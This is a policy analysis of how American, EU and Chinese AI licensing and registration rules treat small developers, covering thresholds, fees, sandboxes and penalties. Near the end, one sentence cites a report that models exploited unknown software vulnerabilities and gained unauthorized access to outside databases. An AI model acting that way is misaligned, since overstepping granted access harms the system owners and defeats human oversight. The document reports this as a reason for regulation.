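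Mowshowitz objects to the fast track chiefly because he thinks the short form should depend mostly on what a system can do, and much less on what its developer means to do with it. He thought self-driving cars belonged on the list and was uneasy about image generators. He also asked how the agency would know that a developer was using a system only as it claimed. He would rather give easy waivers to applicants whose work cannot create any new danger.

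One of his readers, Jules Robins, pointed to a related gap. A powerful model may acquire broad abilities while it learns a narrow task. For example, a system might have to model much of the world to predict supply and demand very well. The agency would then have let a general system through with little scrutiny because the form labeled it narrow.

The objection is sound for models that start out general, since a developer can call such a model a fraud detector without changing it. It has less force for a system that forecasts the weather from weather data and can do nothing else. Mowshowitz suspected that the fast track was mostly for small fine-tuning jobs, such as adapting a large model for a recommendation engine, and he was inclined to leave those alone. For those jobs, the short form would work much like relying on somebody else's approval, because the agency would already have examined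 the original model.

Under the bill, knowingly making a false statement on an application is a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Failing to apply is a misdemeanor punishable by six months to a year. The drafters relied on criminal penalties where they had given up inspection. Penalties this severe should deter most founders from deliberately mislabeling a model, but they won't prevent a developer from mislabeling one by mistake.

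Other critics objected to requiring permits at all. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint," meaning that people would need the government's permission to publish. If he is right, a shorter form would not make the bill constitutional.

### The billion-dollar exemption of 2025

A year later the Center published a new draft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, that needed no fast track. As the Center for AI Policy (2025) described it, the act would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and those that make only narrow AI with limited applications. Other developers would hire independent auditors to confirm that their safeguards could prevent a catastrophe. A federal office would review the audits and could demand further safeguards before issuing a permit to deploy.

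This exemption is a far larger concession to new firms than anything in the earlier bill. The challenger with $100 million to spend on computing would have gained little from a lower fee. Now it doesn't have to apply or wait for a decision, and it would still be exempt if it grew ninefold.

The authority gives up a lot of oversight in exchange. Under the 2024 bill, a developer that trained a dangerous system for $50 million would have had to register it, test it every month and stop at the tripwire. Under the 2025 version, the same developer would need no permit. As chips and methods improve, developers can train more capable models for the same money each year, so a fixed spending threshold exempts increasingly capable models. How much it exempts also depends on whether the $1 billion applies to spending on one model or to everything a developer has spent on training.

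In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy called the draft ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing in mid-2025, but close to the minimum that would give humanity "a reasonable shot at survival." The draft still exempted nearly every AI developer in the country. The exemption makes sense if only the most expensive models can cause a catastrophe, but is a serious mistake otherwise.

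### Two ways to a federal charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework introduced in October 2026, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, with no exemptions. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, 2026) calls the charter's conditions a "mandatory price of entry" into the industry. A company that breaks them could lose its charter, which would put it out of business.

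According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve charters for AI companies worth $1 billion or more under Jayapal's proposal. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Charter fees would fund the authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it.

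This resembles a simplified route, but the conditions that Jayapal has published apply to large and small companies alike. All of them would have to

- get the charter approved again every ten years,
- have executives sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter, under penalty of perjury,
- give board seats to a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate,
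- appoint an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board,
- recognize a union and bargain with it,
- keep an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger.

Systems that the government considers high-risk would need to pass tests in isolated federal facilities and get approval before release. Jayapal's office also promised "round-the-clock federal oversight," according to Common Dreams. The second route offers essentially the same charter from a different decision-maker. The published terms don't offer smaller companies shorter paperwork, lower fees or a deadline for the decision.

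A small AI developer may still benefit from having an agency decide its application instead of Congress. An agency can publish a form, hire examiners and build a record of decisions that later applicants can learn from, and a company can normally challenge an agency's refusal in court. Congress would presumably have to pass a law for each company, with no timetable and many chances for a rival or a hostile senator to delay it. American legislatures chartered banks and canal companies one at a time in the early nineteenth century, and the resulting favoritism was one reason states moved to general laws that any qualifying company could use. A small developer would probably get its answer sooner than a large one because the large company's route is harder, but the small developer's own burden would be no lighter.

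Under this arrangement, a company's growth could also change whose approval it needs. A firm that received a charter from the Authority when it was worth $900 million may need approval from Congress once investors value it at $1.1 billion, unless the eventual bill lets it keep its charter for the full ten years.

In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal argued that limiting the market to companies that comply would break the hold of the largest technology firms and let "alternative responsible AI models" emerge. A barrier to entry does not by itself bring in new competitors, so her argument has to rest on her other measures, chiefly the rule that a company may own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. When asked whether Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud business and its AI systems, Jayapal said it would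 (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*).

That could help a small developer, which often rents its computers from a company that sells competing models. But the framework would also prohibit cross-equity stakes and exclusive deals between companies. Young AI firms often raise money from cloud providers. If a bill treated those investments as cross-equity stakes, many of these firms would lose a source of capital just as they had to start paying for a charter.

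The framework does not define "AI company." A bill based on it could add a proper simplified route, or define the term so that most small firms need no charter. As published, the framework is more demanding for small developers than any of the other proposals.

### One developer under three proposals

Suppose ten people found a company whose model spots fraudulent insurance claims. Investors value the company at $40 million, it rents its computers, and it spends $300,000 a month on salaries and rent. It trains its own model over four months with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the lowest threshold of the 2024 bill.

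Under that bill, the model starts out as a medium-concern system. The firm registers its plan before training and runs tests in each of the four months. A model that has learned only about insurance claims is unlikely to score 80% on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, so the firm can release it without a permit and without filing the two-page form.

The form matters if the founders instead fine-tune another company's frontier model, because the bill makes it an offense to improve a frontier model without a permit. The cloud provider would presumably hold the hardware permit. The firm needs separate permits for training and deployment, plus a third if it keeps a copy of the weights itself. Fraud detection is on the list of examples, so the firm can use the short form and pays no fee.

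Then its customers ask for an assistant that can handle any kind of office work. The firm loses the fast track because the purpose is now general, even though the underlying model is the same. For the training permit, it has to specify the most capable system it intends to build, explain why that would be safe, offer a theory predicting how the capabilities will develop, and plan to halt if the theory fails. For the deployment permit, it needs evidence that the system is robustly aligned, and plans for tracing it, monitoring it, shutting it down and keeping it out of countries without adequate AI laws. The firm's resources and reputation count toward the score.

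The deployment permit covers the final version of the model, so the firm cannot get it until training is over. Waiting for two consecutive 60-day decisions costs the firm $1.2 million in salaries and rent over four months, not including what it pays to have the theory written.

Under the 2025 bill the same firm files nothing, whichever product it makes, because it spends nowhere near $1 billion on training.

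Under the charter framework, a company with ten employees has to apply for a charter before it does business, assuming that a bill's definition of an AI company covers it. Its executives sign 40 quarterly certifications before the charter comes up for renewal. If its board consists of two founders and an investor, the three new members make up half of the enlarged board. If the company hires a chief safety officer instead of appointing an existing employee, its staff grows by a tenth.

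The charter's conditions could also rule out some of the firm's business. Jayapal wants to ensure that AI cannot deny or delay access to health care. A model that holds up payment for an operation might therefore be illegal, with or without a charter, though one that flags suspicious claims for car repairs would not break that rule. If the government considered the fraud detector a high-risk system, the firm would need a second federal approval before selling it.

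## Simplified procedures for small firms in European and Chinese AI rules

None of those three American proposals is law, but the European Union and China already have AI rules in force that make compliance easier for some developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the relief depends mainly on company size. Under China's rules for public chatbots and similar services, a developer of any size can use a lighter procedure if it relies on a model officials have already examined.

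### How close the AI Act comes to a license

The AI Act does not require permission to train a model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, shows that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These either have certain sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers, or serve as safety components in products such as medical devices.

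Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the sensitive uses, the provider certifies the system itself. If the ten-person company from the earlier example switched from screening insurance claims to selling software that ranks job applicants, it would test its own product, write the documentation, sign a declaration and enter the system in an EU database, without needing anyone's permission.

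Other systems, including many medical devices, need a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a government has designated to assess products. Systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data also need one, unless the provider has followed official technical standards. Selling these systems without the certificate is illegal and the notified body can refuse to issue it, so the certificate works as a license, even though the notified body is often a private company. The official standards are late, so a small biometrics firm may have no way to avoid the outside assessment.

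A developer also needs approval from a national authority to test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the test as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow approval by silence. Firms of every size can use this rule.

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models do not need permission to release them, but they must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Those that use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model must also notify the European Commission, assess the most serious risks and report incidents. The Commission can later restrict a model or have it withdrawn. In the terms used earlier, this is registration with safety duties and a blocking power.

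Hardly anyone has had to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. It postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The relief for small firms is law, but there is little experience to show whether it works.

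### Small firms and small mid-caps

The Act takes its definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) from a 2003 Commission recommendation. An SME has fewer than 250 staff, and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. The Omnibus added a second group, small mid-caps, which have outgrown the SME limits but have fewer than 750 staff, and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million.

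The new category addresses a problem seen in the American data on compliance costs, where firms of around 500 employees bore the heaviest relative burden. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union similarly justifies the category by saying that small mid-caps face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs but suddenly come under the rules for large enterprises. It gave them only some of the relief available to SMEs.

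| Relief in the AI Act | SME | Small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management in proportion to size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified elements of quality management | Yes, if it has no partner or linked enterprises | No |
| Priority in national sandboxes | Yes | No |
| Priority in an EU-level sandbox | Yes | Yes |
| Lower fees for conformity assessment | Yes | No |
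| Lower limit on fines | Yes | Yes, except for prohibited practices |

A fast-growing company still loses some protection when it outgrows the SME limits, though less than before. Revenue is also a poor indicator of what an AI developer can build. A laboratory with 200 staff, almost no sales and several hundred million euros from investors could count as an SME, because a company has to meet only one of the two financial limits.

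### The documentation form and quality management

The technical documentation for a high-risk system describes its design, data and testing. SMEs and small mid-caps may present this information in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. They must still cover every subject the EU AI Act lists, so the simplified form mostly reduces the amount of writing.

The original Act of 2024 already required the Commission to create a simplified documentation form for SMEs. Two years later the Omnibus repeated that the Commission "shall establish" the form, again without a deadline. A firm that chooses simplified documentation must use this form, so until the Commission publishes it, firms cannot use the option or make the savings the Commission expected.

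Relief from the quality management duty could be worth more, because setting up the system was the largest cost in the CEPS estimates. The Act relaxes the duty in two ways. First, every provider may fit its system to the size of its organization. The Omnibus added that this applies in particular to SMEs and small mid-caps, but the general rule already covered them, so this probably changes little.

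The second is more substantial. Originally, only microenterprises, with fewer than ten staff, could meet certain parts of the requirement in a simplified way. Now all SMEs can, provided they have no partner or linked enterprises. Broadly, a firm fails this condition if it owns a quarter or more of another company, or if another company owns that much of it, although the EU definition exempts venture capital funds and some other investors. An AI startup that took a large investment from a cloud provider might not qualify.

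An SME's savings will depend on guidelines that the Commission has to write. Based on CEPS's estimate of set-up costs, a hypothetical one-third cut would save the firm between €64,000 and €110,000, a significant amount for a company of ten people. But the guidelines must not lower the level of protection, so the Commission can remove procedures only where it thinks a small firm can be equally careful without them.

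### Fees and sandboxes

The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to charge SMEs lower fees, in proportion to their size and the size of their market, but does not set a percentage. The provision does not shorten the assessment, and it does not help a maker of hiring software, which assesses its own product and pays no notified body.

The Omnibus made the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, responsible for these outside assessments when a provider builds the system on its own general-purpose model or when the system forms part of a very large online platform. Few small firms are likely to sell such systems. The AI Office will delegate the testing to notified bodies, which the provider will pay directly.

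Every EU country must have a sandbox running by August 2, 2027, alone or jointly with other countries. Under *Article 62*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, SMEs with an office in the Union get priority access if they meet the selection criteria. They also generally enter free of charge. But priority does not guarantee a place, so a country that opens a sandbox with five places can satisfy the rule while turning away nearly every small firm that applies.

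Each firm in a sandbox agrees on a plan with the authority. The Act's duties still apply, but a firm that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines. The authority then writes a report that the firm can use in its conformity assessment, which the firm must still complete.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that priority access now extends to small mid-caps. This applies only to an EU-level sandbox, which the AI Office may choose to set up and which would cover only the systems the Office supervises. The rule on national sandboxes still mentions only SMEs. Countries have until next August to open their sandboxes, so it is too early to judge from the number of entrants whether priority helps.

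### Fines and the code of practice

The EU AI Act sets three levels of maximum fine. The compliance site Agent Liability EU lists them as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The limit is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for an SME.

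An SME with a turnover of €40 million that breaks the rules on high-risk systems can be fined at most €1.2 million, instead of the ordinary limit of €15 million. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €140 million now has a limit of €4.2 million for the same breach. For a prohibited practice, the SME's limit is €2.8 million, but the small mid-cap's is the full €35 million, a quarter of its annual turnover.

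This protection does not cover providers of general-purpose models, the developers most relevant to a licensing regime. A separate article of the Act caps their fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, with no lower cap for SMEs. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum on a startup, but investors would have to trust it not to.

Developers of general-purpose models have a different concession in the code of practice, a voluntary 2025 document they can follow to show compliance with the Act. The Act requires reporting commitments under the code to reflect differences in size and capacity. Under the code's chapter on the most serious risks, SMEs and small mid-caps may give less detail in their safety reports to the AI Office, to the extent that their size requires, and may ask the Office for help. But that chapter applies to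 models presumed risky because of the computing power used to train them, and few small companies train such models. Those that do resemble the $100 million challenger discussed earlier, and a shorter report saves a company of that kind little money.

### Duties that stay the same

A small provider of a high-risk system has the same substantive duties as a large one. It must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, give users proper instructions, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is accurate and secure. After release, it must monitor the product and report serious incidents. The simplified quality management rules do not excuse it from any of these duties, and the bans on certain AI practices apply to firms of every size. Lewis Silkin warned clients that risk management, documentation and conformity assessment remain unchanged under the Omnibus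 and take considerable time to build.

The Act therefore eases paperwork and penalties for small firms but keeps the safety requirements strict. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), the trade group ACT (The App Association) welcomes the Omnibus for addressing several of its members' complaints that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies, but says that gaps remain.

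Two provisions that apply to firms of any size may help small firms more than the simplified form. One lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk despite having a listed use, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must record its reasoning, show it to authorities on request, and register the system. The Omnibus shortened that registration. A small firm that qualifies avoids all the high-risk duties, but it bears the risk of having judged wrongly.

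The other is the postponement, which gave a company with a hiring tool 16 more months before it has to pay for compliance. That is worth more to most startups than a shorter document. But the timetable also protects products already on sale, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before its deadline generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. If one company launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and another launches an identical one in January 2028, only the second has to comply from the start.

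That meets even Stigler's narrow definition of a barrier to entry. The advantage should fade fairly quickly for AI products because developers change them often, and small firms already selling products benefit from it too. Still, it is odd in a law that also gives startups so much help.

### China's two procedures

China's rules come closer to a license. Its 2023 interim measures cover generative AI services for the public that have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity," meaning they could spread opinions or move people to act. A company that offers its own model in such a service must complete a procedure that Chinese law misleadingly calls a filing.

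Under the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a company gets a form from the provincial cyberspace office and carries out its own assessment. It then submits the form with a security assessment report, its user agreement and privacy policy, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts with and without its extra content filters, so that officials can see the model's unfiltered output.

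The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the office is dissatisfied, the company has to revise the documents or adjust the model and resubmit them. Otherwise, the office passes the application to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also reviews the documents and the model. A company that passes this second review receives a filing number, and one that fails has to start over.

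This filing is a license under the definition used here because the authority can refuse permission after testing the product. Local officials also describe it as an approval. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports that an assistant made by Mercedes-Benz "passed the review" of several national authorities and became the first such product from a foreign company to be approved for operation in the city.

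The second procedure, registration, is for companies whose public services directly call a model that has already been filed, usually through an online API. They do not need a security assessment report. Local cyberspace offices handle registration, and successful applicants display a launch number instead of a filing number.

According to the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, the office issues the number only after a successful review, so this procedure is stricter than ordinary registration and an applicant can presumably fail. The guide lists the same documents for both procedures, except that registration does not require the security report. Read literally, the guide would require a startup that has trained no models to submit rules for labeling training data. Local offices may well be more flexible, but the lighter procedure still seems to require a fair amount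 of preparation.

Many of these companies must also file their algorithms with the national regulator within ten working days after launching the service. This is a separate duty that also applies to recommendation systems. Because the filing can follow the launch, it is more like ordinary registration than the procedure called "registration" is.

### How many services get through, and how fast

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed China's national filing and 435 applications had been registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator announced 48 more filings and 46 more registrations for January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert recorded another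 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 filings and 530 registrations by the end of April 2026.

Registrations are growing faster than filings. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) reported 233 registrations and 439 filings at the end of June 2025. Over the next ten months, registrations more than doubled, while filings slightly less than doubled. Filing, the harder procedure, still has more successful applicants, which is surprising because building a product on someone else's model is much cheaper than training one. Perhaps many companies adapt a model enough to need their own filing, or some small applications never register.

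Nearly 900 filings show that a license requirement does not have to reduce a market to a few companies. The totals count only successful filings, so they give neither a refusal rate nor the number of developers the requirement deterred. They also do not separate startups from large companies that file several models.

Filing in Beijing used to take about four months. Officials cut the average to two by giving applicants one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a report on a city press conference in February. That reduction would be worth $3 million to the small developer in the earlier example. The guidance resembles Salvador's suggestion that an agency work closely with entrants, although Beijing apparently does not reserve it for small companies.

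The figure comes from officials describing their own success, and Beijing is not a typical place to apply. The city had 216 filed models by then, more than a quarter of the national total, so its staff have had far more practice than those in most provinces. The report gave no average time for registration, so it is impossible to say how many weeks a company saves by using a filed model.

### Relying on an approval upstream

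In China, a company can use the lighter procedure, called registration, if its service calls a model that has already passed the full filing. Eligibility doesn't depend on size, so a three-person startup that trains its own chatbot for the public must complete the full filing, while a company with 100,000 employees that only calls an approved model can register. Judging by its keyword lists and test questions, the Chinese review mainly covers the risk of what models say. Relying on the earlier approval seems reasonable for that risk, because a service that calls a model directly keeps much of the original developer's control over its output.

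It is not always clear what counts as direct use of another company's model, and building on one does not guarantee access to the lighter procedure. The Mercedes-Benz assistant uses Skylark, a model from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister company, but it went through the full national filing. Mercedes-Benz may have altered the model or combined it with one of its own.

The arrangement makes it easier to become a customer of an approved developer than to compete with one, and a newcomer with its own model gets no relief for being small. The 530 registered applications may increase competition among products, but each also brings business to a company that already holds a filing.

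The AI Act has no equivalent shortcut. The hiring-software company would have the same duties if it built its product on OpenAI's model as if it had trained the model itself, but it would have a right to information. The Act requires the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. If someone turns another company's finished system into a high-risk one, the original company must also share its documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, in which case a small firm that wanted to do so would need another supplier. Suppliers that break either rule now risk a fine.

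## Defining a small developer by the size of the company

Europe uses staff numbers and turnover to define which AI companies are small. American frontier AI laws usually apply two tests. The first is based on training compute and determines whether the law covers a developer. The second is based on the company's revenue or spending and determines whether its duties are light or heavy. None of these laws requires a license, but Congress could use a test like the second to decide who gets a simplified licensing route.

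A compute threshold alone will not exempt small companies for long. Only a few models have been trained with more than 10^26 operations so far, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Under *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law will cover it, how simple that is to work out, and whether anyone besides the developer can check. The same criteria suit a test in a licensing law, because founders need to know which route will apply before they can budget for it.

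### Revenue, AI spending, staff and valuation

Revenue is a fairly good sign of whether a company can pay for compliance. Auditors and tax authorities already check it, and listed companies publish it. But many AI developers are private, and SB 53 does not require them to file their revenue with the state, so outsiders have to rely on press reports. A test based on the previous year's revenue lets a developer know in January whether it will count as small that year. However, a company trains a model before it sells it, and last year's revenue is a poor guide to the size of a company whose sales have since grown tenfold.

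Developers spend on AI before they make sales, so spending can identify a laboratory that is building a powerful system before it has any sales. This measure also appeals to legislators who want to spare startups. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin argued that tying coverage to substantial research spending would save smaller innovators from "unnecessary federal red tape."

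A company's spending on AI is hard to measure because ordinary accounts do not list it separately. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts whatever a company pays to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure or evaluate AI, regardless of how its accountants record the payment. A company that trains models and serves customers on the same computers has to divide the cost between the two uses, and only someone with access to its internal records can check the division. Spending on security and evaluation counts too, so a developer that spends more on safety moves closer to the threshold for heavier duties. This hardly matters when the threshold is $1 billion, but it could if the threshold were much lower.

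Staff numbers are simple to count and can be checked against payroll records. They give a rough idea of whether a company can spare anyone for paperwork, but very little idea of what it can build, since a laboratory with 50 researchers can rent as much computing power as its investors will pay for. Headcount will be even less informative if AI takes over more of the research, as the largest developers intend. No American frontier law or bill discussed here bases its threshold on staff numbers.

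The charter framework bases its $1 billion line on valuation, which reflects what investors expect a company to become. A promising laboratory can therefore exceed the line before it has any sales. But a listed company's valuation changes every trading day, and a private company's is known only when it raises money. The private company's figure is negotiated, often for shares with special rights, and may be a year old when an official needs it. A developer cannot confidently predict its valuation before starting a training run.

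### Five American tests

The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same company-size threshold. New York's original text differed from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two, according to *The new frontier* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed in July. Dunne (2026) says the three laws look deliberately coordinated, with California requiring transparency, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding independent audits.

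New York's version is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). The Illinois test appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same figure for the law as enacted. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) (H.R. 9917), two federal bills introduced on July 23, 2026, take other approaches. The table gives the figures in their July texts.

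| Law or bill | Compute test | Company test | Period | Developers that fail the company test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | Preceding calendar year | Lighter duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | Preceding calendar year | Lighter duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | Preceding calendar year | Lighter duties |
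| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Preceding 36 months, checked monthly | Lighter duties |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months, checked monthly | Duties of a lower tier |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices | At least $500 million in revenue from the AI system itself | Preceding calendar year | No duties |

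The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier covers any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its revenue threshold for large developers is only $50 million over three years, an average of less than $17 million a year and about a thirtieth of California's figure. For most developers, the spending test will therefore determine whether they count as large.

Which of two companies counts as large can depend on whether a law measures revenue or AI spending. Suppose one company earned $400 million and spent $600 million on AI in each of the past three years, while another earned $2 billion and spent $200 million on AI. If both train a frontier model, California treats only the second as large. The FRONTIER Act would treat only the first as large, because the second spent just $600 million on AI in 36 months. This matters because, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section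 Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on the same subjects.

A large developer under the FRONTIER Act would have to publish a safety framework, pay for an independent audit each year and send the government regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of frontier models. Before it could develop or operate a frontier model, it would also have to pay a fee and have a current disclosure statement on file, which is a form of registration rather than a license. A very large developer would also need a licensed verification organization to assess its safety practices continuously and report at least every six months.

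New York has a similar filing requirement and charges large developers the cost of administering the law in "pro rata shares." The provision doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If New York divides the cost equally, a company that has just passed $500 million will pay as much as Google.

Dollar thresholds need updating, and approaches to this differ a lot. In California the department only recommends changes, and the legislature has to pass them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Homeland Security Department to update its definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, taking into account the burden on small businesses. Annual updates would keep the threshold current, but a developer starting a long training run could not be sure which rules would apply when it finished.

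The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but never lower them, which protects small developers from unexpectedly being covered. But officials would also have to take account of more efficient chips and algorithms, which would usually be a reason to lower the spending threshold.

### Duties below California's revenue line

SB 53 does not exempt a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less. The developer still has to

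- publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model,
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger,
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds,
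- refrain from silencing or punishing employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger, and tell those employees about their rights.

The transparency report could fit on one page. It lists the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The developer does not have to report whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities.

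Only a large developer has to add summaries of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and explain material changes within 30 days. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must also give employees a way to report dangers anonymously.

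The difference in penalties is even larger than the difference in duties. SB 53 provides fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. California's attorney general might still be able to use the state's general law against unlawful business practices. The employee protections are stronger, because an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, obtain a court order against the company and recover legal fees.

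The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach to penalties. Developers in the lowest tier have lighter duties but face the same maximum fine for transparency and reporting violations, $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. A startup that published its transparency report 30 days late could in theory owe $30 million. A court would probably impose far less, but an investor reading the bill would see the maximum first. The Commerce Department could also suspend any frontier developer's model, regardless of the developer's size, for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

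California's legislature found that the state should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but added that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The dangers have since become less hypothetical. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that in the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The report lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces as it implements the law.

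There may be little official evidence on that question. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing incident reports in January 2027, but the data will be anonymous and combined, and SB 53 does not require a breakdown by company size. Even if it did, a low count for small developers would prove little, since the law does not fine them for failing to report.

### Companies that do not fit

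Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that Ilya Sutskever and two partners founded in June 2024, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If a company in that position trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would put it in the lighter category, because money from investors is not revenue. The company would not have to publish a transparency report until it made the model available to outsiders, so the state might learn nothing about the model unless there was a serious incident.

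The FRONTIER Act would also miss this case, although its sponsors seem to have designed it for this purpose. A developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the spending and revenue thresholds, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier. A spending test alone would catch it, as would a valuation test, since investors reportedly valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion. In a licensing regime, the revenue test would give a simplified route to a company that could easily afford the full application.

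Conversely, a ten-person subsidiary of a large company looks small on its own, but its parent can pay for lawyers and computers. Affiliate rules therefore combine the revenue of companies that control one another or have the same owner. Under SB 53, if a retailer with $10 billion in sales owned a ten-person laboratory that trained a frontier model, the laboratory would be a large frontier developer from its first day.

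The rule can also treat companies as large even though they are independent in practice. SB 53 makes no exception for investment funds, unlike the European definition of a small company. If a private equity fund controls both an AI startup and a supermarket chain, the supermarkets' revenue could make the startup count as large, even if the startup never receives any of it. But a startup that is 30% owned by a cloud provider may still count as small, because a 30% stake often does not amount to control, and SB 53 sets no ownership threshold for control.

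The federal bills treat the subsidiary differently. The AI Kill Switch Act counts only revenue from the covered AI system, so the retailer's other sales would not matter. The FRONTIER Act appears to contain a drafting mistake. It defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary," whereas the state laws cover both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the bill would count a parent that owned the laboratory through a holding company but ignore one that owned it directly. A court might interpret the clause to cover direct ownership too, but Congress could fix it by changing a few words.

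New York's law, at least, covers nonprofits, because its definition of a person includes nongovernmental organizations. It exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research, and the AI Kill Switch Act exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It is less clear what counts as a nonprofit's revenue, which SB 53 does not define. Charities normally record donations as revenue, so a nonprofit laboratory that received $600 million in gifts might be a large developer, while a company that raised the same sum by selling shares would not be, even though both could spend the money on the same model.

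Crowell & Moring read the state laws as applying to any developer, including a foreign one, whose models are accessible to users in those states. SB 53 also sets no geographical limit on the revenue it counts, but foreign revenue can be hard to check. A private company in Beijing publishes no accounts that California officials can rely on, and it may have no property in California from which the state could collect a fine.

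The FRONTIER Act may also undercount foreign spending, because it counts only amounts paid "in interstate or foreign commerce." Foreign commerce normally means trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese laboratory could argue that salaries it pays in China to Chinese engineers do not count, and so be treated as smaller than an American competitor with the same budget.

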